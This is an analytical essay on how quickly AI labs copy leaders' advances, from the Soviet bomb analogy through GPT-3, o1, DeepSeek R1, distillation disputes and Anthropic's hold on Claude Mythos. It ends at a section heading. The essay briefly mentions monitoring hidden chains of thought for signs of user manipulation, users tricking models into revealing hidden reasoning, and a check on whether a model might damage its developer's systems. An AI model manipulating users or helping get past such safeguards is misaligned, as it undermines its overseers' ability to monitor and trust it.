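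Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, received clear information about American progress but could not tell his colleagues where it came from. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of David Holloway's research on the programme, Kurchatov passed the information on by suggesting promising lines of work in meetings and seminars, and other physicists then investigated them. Soviet leaders were also well informed, yet they felt no urgency even when the United States was about to test its first bomb in July 1945. A KGB officer attributed this to doubts held by Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief.

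The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Two weeks later the Soviet State Defense Committee issued a secret edict, signed by Stalin, that put Beria in charge of a Special Committee to oversee all work on atomic energy, including an atomic bomb. The edict created a directorate to run the laboratories and factories, and released the munitions minister from his post to head it. It ordered broad surveys for uranium at home and mining in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. It barred outside organisations from demanding information about the work without special permission. It also instructed Beria to organise foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs.

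In the same month, the American government published the Smyth Report, its official technical history of the project. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out that autumn to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details. It quotes their claim that any physicist could have worked out the contents of their book from the Smyth Report and recent literature. But explaining a bomb on paper is much easier than making one, and Soviet intelligence had its own sources inside the American project. The Smyth Report may have helped the Soviets most by confirming what their spies had told them, though that is conjecture.

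The spies also supplied a bomb design. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, one Soviet intelligence document described in great detail the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, and it helped Soviet engineers build an exact copy. In June 1946 the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered a new design bureau to have a plutonium bomb ready for ground testing by 1 January 1948. The test took place in August 1949, about 20 months late.

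### Proof, priority and design

The Soviet bomb depended on the knowledge that a bomb would work, a political decision to put vast resources into building one, and a design. These came at different times, so they can be judged separately to some extent.

Spies' evidence that a bomb was feasible was enough for the Soviet Union to start a small project in 1942, but not a large one. Hiroshima then removed any remaining doubt and showed what the weapon could do to a city. It is hard to tell which of these moved Stalin. According to a catalogue summary of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin launched the crash programme after Hiroshima showed that the bomb could be built. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, Hiroshima alerted him to the bomb's strategic importance. Both can be true, but they have different implications for restraint. If Stalin mainly needed proof,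 a successful test that his spies confirmed might have been enough. If he needed to see the weapon's importance, a bomb that the Americans had built but never used might have moved him less.

Making the bomb the top national priority made the largest visible difference to the Soviet project. Before August 1945, Kurchatov had good intelligence and capable physicists but no industrial programme on the necessary scale. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* credits outstanding pre-war physics with the project's scientific foundation, and the centrally planned economy with letting leaders concentrate resources on it once it had top priority. The stolen design saved work and reduced the risk of failure at the first test, but the Soviets still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

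If the United States had never built a bomb, the Soviet programme would have had none of the three kinds of help. The four years between Hiroshima and the Soviet test therefore mostly show how long copying took, as does the five-month gap between Labs A and B.

### How far the comparison goes

The nuclear case supports both views of the leader's restraint, at different times. In March 1939 two laboratories were level, and neither could keep a result secret by not publishing it. By 1945 the United States was far ahead, and no rival was close to taking its place. The German army had handed its programme to a civilian ministry in 1942, because the work would not decide the war soon enough. Stopping the American programme would probably have delayed the first bomb by years.

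By most accounts, AI labs are much closer together than the American and Soviet bomb programs were. They already give AI the kind of priority that Stalin gave the bomb only after Hiroshima, so a rival's success would change less. It could still affect whether a lab's managers give more people and computing power to a new line of research they doubt.

Wartime governments could impose secrecy and command whole industries, whereas AI companies need to sell products that competitors can examine. Even with a good bomb design, a country trying to catch up still had to mine uranium and build reactors, while an AI lab can often try a new method on chips it already has. The time the Soviet Union took to copy the bomb is therefore no guide to how quickly one AI lab can copy another. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb's development for lessons about other technologies, recommends treating this history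 as an account of a journey through "a nearby land" rather than as a map.

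## Language models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, 2019 to 2022

AI labs copied one another's early language models within months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Between 2019 and 2022, labs published so much about these models that outsiders can date each follower's progress and sometimes learn what prompted it. None of the models from that period is near today's frontier, and the leading labs have since become much more secretive about their methods.

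### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, spam or abuse at scale. OpenAI also withheld the training code and the dataset, which came from 8 million web pages. It published a much smaller version of the model, code for generating text with it, a technical paper and samples of the full model's writing.

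For a rival lab, the paper and the samples mattered more than the weights. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI expected further gains from more data and computing power. Rivals therefore learned that scaling up worked and roughly how far OpenAI had taken it. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result, but it hoped to limit how many did and to give the field time to discuss what labs should publish.

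OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, five times as large as GPT-2. Withholding the weights had not stopped well-equipped labs from matching GPT-2 within about six months.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 influenced what other labs released. The start-up Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also adopted staged releases. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. No one gave the public a model of GPT-2's full size for six months, until two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy in late August. By the time OpenAI published the full model in November, others had already released larger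 ones.

OpenAI's example did not change the arrival date, but it delayed public access by about half a year. That delay depended on the goodwill of every capable group, as Joliot had warned Szilard it would.

### GPT-3 and its followers

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It kept the weights private and later let customers use the model through an online service. Ben Cottier, a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced what other labs did next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and corresponded with or interviewed about 30 experts. He also searched for other models trained with at least a third as much computation as GPT-3.

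The table gives Cottier's estimates of when the main followers finished training. Several announced their models months later.

| Model | Developer | End of training | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | better |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 12 | possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | 13 | similar |
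| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | July 2021 | 14 | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | July 2021 | 14 | probably as good |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | September 2021 | 16 | probably as good |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | 18 | better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | similar |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and partners | July 2022 | 26 | similar |

Most of these labs were trying to improve on GPT-3 or adapt it to another language. Meta wanted a close copy that it could share with researchers, and *OPT* (2022) describes models that roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. Meta published its version 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier counted it as the first successful replication, although it scored about 2 percent worse on average. He later had doubts about calling it that.

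Cottier concluded that, across all the followers, the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train such large models. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that experiments and failed runs brought the total to about $49 million. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3, got free chips from a cloud company but not enough of them, and ended up with a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

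The richest labs, Google and DeepMind (which Google's parent company owned), already had the chips, engineers and data, but Cottier found that they lacked "the insight of how useful GPT-3-like models are" and how reliably scale would improve them. Once they saw GPT-3 succeed, they built their own, so OpenAI's proof that such a model was feasible mattered more to them than anything else it published.

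Only a lab with enough chips could have taken OpenAI's place. EleutherAI believed in scaling but lacked the chips, so its dependence on OpenAI's example is weak evidence about whether another lab could have replaced OpenAI. Google had the chips and still took 18 months after reading OpenAI's paper. Meta's project lasted about 78 days but began roughly 17 months after the paper, which also suggests that decisions took longer than the work. By then, Meta could use faster chips and free software that NVIDIA had published for training large models.

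### How much the GPT-3 paper sped up its rivals

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work of Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of one to 18 months. He started by asking when researchers would have expected someone to use as much computing power as GPT-3 did. The average trend in earlier models suggested about 25 months after the GPT-3 paper, while the most ambitious earlier projects suggested only two. One researcher thought GPT-3 had moved other labs forward by about a year. A weighted average of these three estimates came to 11 months. Cottier lowered it to six, partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018, and partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising.

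The result is a judgement, and the three inputs differ by almost two years, but it allows the kind of rough calculation that the example of Labs A and B required. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. DeepMind finished Gopher 14 months later. If DeepMind would have needed another six months without OpenAI's example, a model equivalent to GPT-3 would have arrived about 20 months later than GPT-3 did. The visible gap of 14 months would then understate OpenAI's effect on the arrival date, though by less than half. Cottier's interval gives a total delay of 15 to 32 months.

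DeepMind's own plans are the main reason not to raise the figure. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind therefore had a programme under way before the GPT-3 paper appeared, though it was not entirely independent, since Irving had come from OpenAI and everyone involved had seen GPT-2.

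OpenAI also kept GPT-3 secret at first, which is a better test of secrecy than the release of GPT-2. Cottier estimates that the company could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that it had delayed the paper partly because of worries about advanced AI, but that a few months hardly counted. DeepMind waited longer, announcing Gopher a year after training it. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed other labs significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much. OpenAI had already published a paper in January 2020 on scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size, data and computing power and its performance. That paper gave rivals much of the argument for building GPT-3 four months before the GPT-3 paper came out.

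OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and did not promote it with a blog post. Public interest stayed low for about seven weeks, until early users of the online service posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up the labs that followed OpenAI, ahead of donated computing power and free software. He could not tell whether DeepMind and Google reacted to the paper, to the demonstrations or to what they had heard privately.

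### LaMDA, Claude and the release of ChatGPT

Two labs had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both held them back. One of them, Google, publicly presented LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. The presentation showed that such a product was possible, but Google did not offer it for general use, citing the risk that it would repeat biases, hateful language or false information. In August 2022, Google began letting selected users try a few restricted demonstrations.

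Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei expected that a release could bring fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and chose to keep testing the model internally. According to NDTV, he later said on a podcast that he had feared a release would set off an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) adds that he called the decision "very commercially expensive". Amodei has an interest in presenting the decision this way, but Anthropic did lose the chance to release first.

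OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within five days. Other labs were surprised by how many people wanted to talk to a language model, but not by the technology. OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models for months. To use the distinction from the nuclear case, ChatGPT changed how much priority companies gave the technology more than it changed their belief that it would work.

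Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. It could move this quickly because it already had LaMDA, and Bard ran on a version of that model. Anthropic also launched Claude in March. Investors responded quickly too. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, and Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

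Anthropic kept Claude off the market for three to five months before ChatGPT was released. This delayed the chatbot boom by at most that long, and perhaps not at all, since a chatbot from an unknown company might have attracted far less attention. Some observers have speculated that people at OpenAI heard about Claude and hurried to release a chatbot of their own. No firm evidence supports this, but if it is true, withholding Claude did not even keep OpenAI, the most important rival, from learning that such a chatbot could be built. Google held LaMDA back for longer. If LaMDA was good enough to cause the same excitement in May 2021, Google's restraint delayed the boom by 18 months, but LaMDA may not have been good enough.

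Neither lab stopped building better models. Google trained PaLM while withholding LaMDA, and Anthropic continued its research. Their restraint could therefore delay later capabilities only indirectly, by delaying the investment that a popular product attracts. Delaying the investment boom by a few months need not have delayed those capabilities by as much. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, in August 2022. The main labs could already pay for their next models, and GPT-4 would probably have brought in money and customers in the spring of 2023 even without ChatGPT. A later boom would also have delayed government attention, offsetting some of the time gained for regulation.

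### Would someone else have scaled up language models?

Some researchers who remember the period believe that without OpenAI, no one would have pursued large language models seriously for many years. Many academics doubted the scaling laws when OpenAI published them, and an unfashionable idea can be neglected for a long time, as neural networks once were. Amodei's recollection is partly consistent with this. He told Fortune (2023) that he and his Anthropic co-founders had been "among the first believers" in scaling, which he said had since become much more widely accepted.

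Others think that someone else would have reached the same point within months because costs were falling. Cottier estimated that Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of what OpenAI had paid two years earlier, mostly because of better chips. As the price fell, more labs could afford to try, which made it more likely that at least one would succeed.

Falling costs are a good reason to expect that someone would eventually have built a model like GPT-3, but they don't show when. The labs best placed to replace OpenAI could have paid for GPT-3 in 2020. Turc told Cottier that Google had the resources even before OpenAI built it, though she did not know whether Google would have made it a priority. Trends in computing power don't narrow down the date much either. Depending on which earlier models Cottier included, the average trend reached GPT-3's level between nine months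 and more than six years after the GPT-3 paper.

In January 2020, before the GPT-3 paper, Google announced Meena, a chatbot it had trained with about a third of GPT-3's computation. Microsoft, which was supplying OpenAI with computing power, had built the largest language model before GPT-3. These projects make it unlikely that, without the paper, a model of GPT-3's size would have been delayed by many years. But Meena was a small model that Google trained for a long time, so it is not evidence that Google was about to build something that large. A delay of only a few months also seems unlikely, because DeepMind still needed seven months after the paper to train a comparable model, even with a programme under way and GPT-3 to encourage it.

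The two sides may also have different scenarios in mind. If OpenAI had stayed silent about GPT-3 and the scaling laws, other labs would still have had GPT-2 to build on, and Cottier's estimate of six months applies to roughly that case. If OpenAI had never existed, those labs would have lacked GPT-2 as well, and part of the growth in model size during 2019 might not have happened. A much longer delay is plausible in that case, although Google had developed a successful language model, BERT, in 2018.

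Internal documents from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft could narrow the disagreement. If DeepMind had approved the computing budget for a model of Gopher's size before May 2020, or Google had a dated plan for a 100-billion-parameter successor to Meena, the estimate of months would look right. If managers had rejected such proposals and approved them only after seeing GPT-3, OpenAI's example mattered more than Cottier supposed. It would also help to know what these labs had heard about GPT-3 before the paper was published, because a plan from early 2020 could have been a response to rumours. Cottier knew almost nothing about these plans, which he gives as one reason for his wide interval.

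## OpenAI's o1 and the labs that followed it

OpenAI built GPT-3 by enlarging a kind of model that other labs already knew how to make. Its o1 model, announced in September 2024, came from a new way of training, and three other labs had released similar models by the end of the year. Some of these labs published detailed papers, which make it clearer than in the GPT-3 case what the followers already knew when OpenAI showed that the method worked.

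### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Language models solve hard problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers had used this technique since 2022, and the software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of it. OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to success. Through this training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the first one failed.

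OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented two graphs of accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students. Accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning and as o1 used more computation on each answer. Both graphs used a logarithmic scale, so each further gain needed several times as much computation as the last. On the 2024 exam, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

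The graphs were probably more useful to rivals than the scores. A single high score might come from an unusual trick or a special set of data, but a smooth curve lets a research director estimate how much results would improve with more spending. OpenAI also said that the limits on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pretraining, which gave labs a reason to try it even if they could not afford a larger base model.

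OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It said it did this for user experience, for competitive advantage and so that it could monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. The announcement included several chains of thought as examples. Rivals therefore had proof that the approach worked and a few samples of the result, but they did not have the method or a large supply of reasoning to train their own models on.

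OpenAI had not yet released the model that scored 74 percent. The public could use only an early version, o1-preview, which scored 45 percent on the same exam.

### How soon the followers arrived

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its R1 reasoning model about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Alibaba's Qwen team previewed QwQ a week later, and Google followed in December. The dates of the later models come from the labs' papers, a table by the research organisation Epoch AI, and *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), which dates the full version of QwQ.

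| Model | Developer | Public date | Months after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 preview | DeepSeek | November 2024 | 2 |
| QwQ preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 3 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 22 January 2025 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | March 2025 | 6 |
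| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 6 |

The followers caught up quickly, at least on the AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores of 50 percent for the QwQ preview, slightly above o1-preview, and 80 percent for R1, slightly above o1. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI also claimed to match o1. The imitation lag may have been longer than these dates suggest, because OpenAI must have had o1 for some time before announcing it.

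A lab that started from nothing on 12 September could hardly have chosen a method, built the software, worked through failed experiments and trained a usable model by November. Either the first followers were already working on related projects, or the method was simple enough to find quickly once they knew it existed. There is evidence for both explanations.

### What DeepSeek had before o1

Seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the algorithm it later used for R1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. The usual method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares a model's answers to the same question with one another.

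For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each gets a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. On a hard question, a rare success therefore has a large effect. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

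In early 2024 DeepSeek used GRPO only on a small scale. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 144,000 prompts, with rewards supplied by a separately trained model. The trained model beat every open-weight model of up to 70 billion parameters on the mathematics tests in the DeepSeekMath paper, but it was far from matching o1.

For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek applied the same algorithm to a base model with 671 billion parameters. It replaced the trained reward model with simple rules that checked the final answer or ran the model's code against tests. It gave the model no human examples of reasoning because it suspected they would limit what the model could discover. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 16 to 78 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to go back over its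 own steps, although DeepSeek had not taught it to.

R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could find a working method without OpenAI's. But the R1 paper does not show that DeepSeek would have looked for one at this scale without o1. In its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning consistently failed to produce meaningful gains on the AIME. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a search technique that had worked for board games, but gave up on both. It succeeded only after moving to larger models.

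News of o1's success could have given DeepSeek a reason to run those larger experiments. The paper does not date the early failures or explain why the team persisted. But one of the larger models appears to have been Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was released a week after o1, so at least some of the successful experiments came after OpenAI's announcement.

DeepSeek also trained a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, chosen because it predated o1 and so could not have learned from o1's reasoning. After the training, it scored 22 percent on the AIME, against 8 percent for Alibaba's own finished version. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out in September 2024 or only used a model from before then. The result shows that the method worked without o1's outputs, but it would show that DeepSeek was already working toward R1 only if the experiment came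 before o1.

### Whether o1 caused the rush

In an online debate about whether Anthropic should stop on its own, one participant used o1 to argue that followers depend heavily on the leaders. The participant said that many researchers had thought of applying reinforcement learning to chains of thought, and some were running small experiments, but other labs put vast resources into the approach only after an impressive public demonstration by OpenAI. Another participant suspected that such breakthroughs often depend on a few people whose direction is unpopular until it succeeds.

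Moonshot's paper gives this argument some support. It cites OpenAI's announcement when explaining Moonshot's use of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and notes that earlier published work had not produced competitive results. This comes close to admitting that published research alone had not been persuasive. The R1 paper also names only a few earlier studies that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, although researchers had been training models on the models' own successful solutions since 2022.

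DeepSeek's early work on GRPO is the best evidence on the other side, though rumours about OpenAI may have influenced it. Press reports of an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematical reasoning had circulated since November 2023, before DeepSeek published the work in 2024. But the reports contained little that another lab could use, and DeepSeek had a general interest in mathematics and in cheaper training.

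Better base models would also have made the approach easier to discover. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning worked well only when the underlying model was capable enough, and labs were already improving those models for other reasons. A small experiment that failed in 2024 might have succeeded in 2025 on a newer model of the same size, and a visible success would have attracted money without OpenAI's help. A delay of many years is therefore unlikely. A delay of several months to perhaps two years seems reasonable, but nobody has made even a rough estimate like Cottier's for GPT-3.

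The participant who cited o1 went much further, guessing that the world would gain 5 to 10 years if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. The participant thought everyone else was following these labs, pursuing dead ends or not seriously trying. The o1 example isn't a direct test of this guess, which is about three labs stopping at once.

The constant-speed version of Gan's model can be used to work out what the guess requires. Suppose the remaining labs are seven months behind and the three leaders would have reached some capability in two years. The capability then arrives five years late if the remaining labs get two thirds of their progress from the leaders, and ten years late if they get about four fifths. Four fifths is close to the share in Gan's own calibration, which came from an opinion. Growth in computing power would shorten both delays.

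The guess also looks less plausible when applied to American labs outside the three. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 146.8 for OpenAI's o3 and 146.2 for Google's best model. These differences are within the margin of error, and xAI, like every other lab, had benefited from the leaders' example. But a lab that can match the leaders has the chips and staff to do a good deal of its own research, and it would still be operating after the other three stopped.

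OpenAI's secrecy about its method could hold other labs back only until a rival published a method that worked. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it released a working recipe and the weights of R1. Any lab that wanted to build a reasoning model could then study both and learn the method from a trailing lab. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes the popularity of GRPO partly to R1's success.

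### Copying a model's outputs

Any lab can learn from the news that a capability is feasible, but distillation also requires the leader's outputs. In the simplest form of distillation, the follower sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The answers are far more useful if they include the reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn each step instead of discovering it by trial and error.

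DeepSeek measured the difference by training two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, one with a long run of reinforcement learning and the other on R1's answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47% | 55% | 40% |
| Distillation from R1 | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| R1 itself | 80% | 72% | 66% |

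Distillation was much more effective and, according to DeepSeek, needed far less computing power. The distilled model still fell short of R1 on all three tests. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A lab that relies on distillation can therefore close most of the gap to the leader with relatively little computing power, but distillation alone won't help it much once the leader's model stops improving.

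OpenAI blocked the most effective form of distillation by hiding o1's raw reasoning. Soon after R1's release, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that some companies hide the chain of thought because this makes distillation much harder, though users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. A follower can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, as scaling01 points out, and this doesn't require seeing the stronger model's reasoning.

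OpenAI claimed to have evidence supporting reports that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had not looked at it closely. DeepSeek wrote in its paper that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs during the final phase of pretraining, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. Any lab that trains on recent web pages absorbs some of the leader's work in this way, even unintentionally.

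### Kimi K3 and the "America First" argument

The dispute over copying grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Observers disagreed about how much of this performance came from Moonshot's research and how much from American models.

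The essay *America First*, published after K3's release, argues that the answer affects whether the United States could slow AI progress without China. It starts from the view, which its author calls simplified, that American labs do the research that advances the frontier while Chinese labs distil the results and quickly release similar models. If that is right, Chinese labs may be racing to keep up but unable to take the lead. Slowing public American models would then slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. Several proposals for an American-only slowdown rely on similar reasoning.

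The author describes the evidence as mostly "a few interesting tweets" and the argument as speculation without much empirical basis. The author cites claims of copying made by Anthropic and by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and asserts that K3 is "definitely borrowing something" from American models. The essay also includes a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of what contributed to K3, but the author doesn't know how confident Leech is in it. Nobody has yet measured how much of each foreign release derives from public American models, and the author would like someone to do so.

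American labs use filters to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, so a lab that depends on those models' outputs should be weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. According to scaling01, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many programming tests that Z.ai reported. In hacking exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute, it only matched Opus 4.5, a model about six months older. This is some indirect evidence that Z.ai depends on American models' outputs, but it covers only one model, and Z.ai may simply have trained GLM-5.2 for popular programming tests.

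Since autumn 2025, Chinese models have also improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Index, a popular ranking that relies heavily on programming and office-style tasks. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but scaling01 also considers that catching up may be easier than leading, that labs may train for well-known tests, and that the fastest-improving Chinese labs may have been lucky. This trend does not appear on Epoch AI's broader index.

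The release dates limit how much copying can explain K3's performance. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol only a week before K3 came out, so Moonshot could hardly have trained K3 on Sol's answers. Where K3 beat Sol, its advantage must have come from older models' outputs, Moonshot's own work, or both.

Chinese labs have also developed techniques that American labs could use. DeepSeek developed GRPO and a design called multi-head latent attention, which makes a large model cheaper to run. It also found a simpler way to spread work evenly among the parts of a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* report introduced MuonClip, a training method that prevents sudden failures that can disrupt large training runs. Moonshot used it to train a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, without one such failure. The *America First* essay itself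 notes that several Chinese techniques have become central to American models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's work contained important innovations, though he thought its low costs fit the industry's trend.

The argument's main weakness is that it assumes a lab that relies on copying can't make advances itself. DeepSeek's comparison shows that a capable lab would also choose to distil, because distilling produces a better small model with much less computing power. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab copies to save computing power or because it has no alternative. If American models stopped improving, a lab that had been copying to save computing power would shift its chips and researchers to its own experiments, and it might slow down much less than its earlier reliance on copying suggested. R1-Zero indicates that DeepSeek, at least, could do such work.

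The shift could still be hard. Amodei said that a Chinese lab could run a stolen Anthropic model without difficulty, but that using it to develop the next model would be substantially harder. He has an interest in presenting Anthropic's knowledge as hard to copy, but DeepSeek's failures with small models and board-game search also show how much trial and error it takes to get from one model to the next. The essay is therefore probably right that a halt by American labs would slow Chinese ones, but there is little support for its stronger suggestion that Chinese labs could not take over.

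The essay also assumes that American labs could slow public releases while continuing to advance internally. That would deny followers new outputs to copy and preserve the American lead. However, like any restraint on release alone, it would hardly delay the arrival date.

### What the measured gaps show

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The usual estimate of the lag for open-weight models is about four months. Chinese and open-weight models overlap only partly, since OpenAI has published the weights of some models and Alibaba has kept some of its own private.

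K3's estimated lag behind the American frontier varies considerably by test. On the Artificial Analysis Index, scaling01 puts it about a month and a half behind, compared with about five months on a preliminary estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index. On difficult mathematics, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

The choice of date affects the measured gap as much. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o3. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Alibaba was therefore about seven months behind the announcement and three months behind the release, and neither date is when OpenAI finished training o3.

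The Chinese and open-weight gaps do not show when a follower would have reached the same capability on its own, because both groups of developers could learn from the leaders throughout. An American model has led since 2023, so Epoch AI's figures include no period in which Chinese labs had to advance without one ahead of them.

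## Anthropic's four-month hold on Claude Mythos in 2026

The two leading American labs are usually closer to each other than Chinese labs are to them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and kept it from the general public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, 16 days later. The short gap suggests that OpenAI did not need Anthropic's example.

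### From first use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. According to the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. Anthropic had never done this with an earlier model.

The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had accidentally left descriptions of it publicly accessible. The company confirmed that some customers were already testing the model, which it called "a step change" in performance.

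The formal announcement came on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They and more than 40 other organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights, but that Fable 5 passes requests about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore got a Mythos-class model without its hacking ability.

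The hold lasted 15 weeks, from first internal use to the release of Fable 5. Some of that time was ordinary preparation, since labs test new models before selling them and Anthropic was still improving this one after February.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers, and wanted to give defenders a head start on repairing important software. It also needed time to build safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the hold.

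### What rivals could still learn

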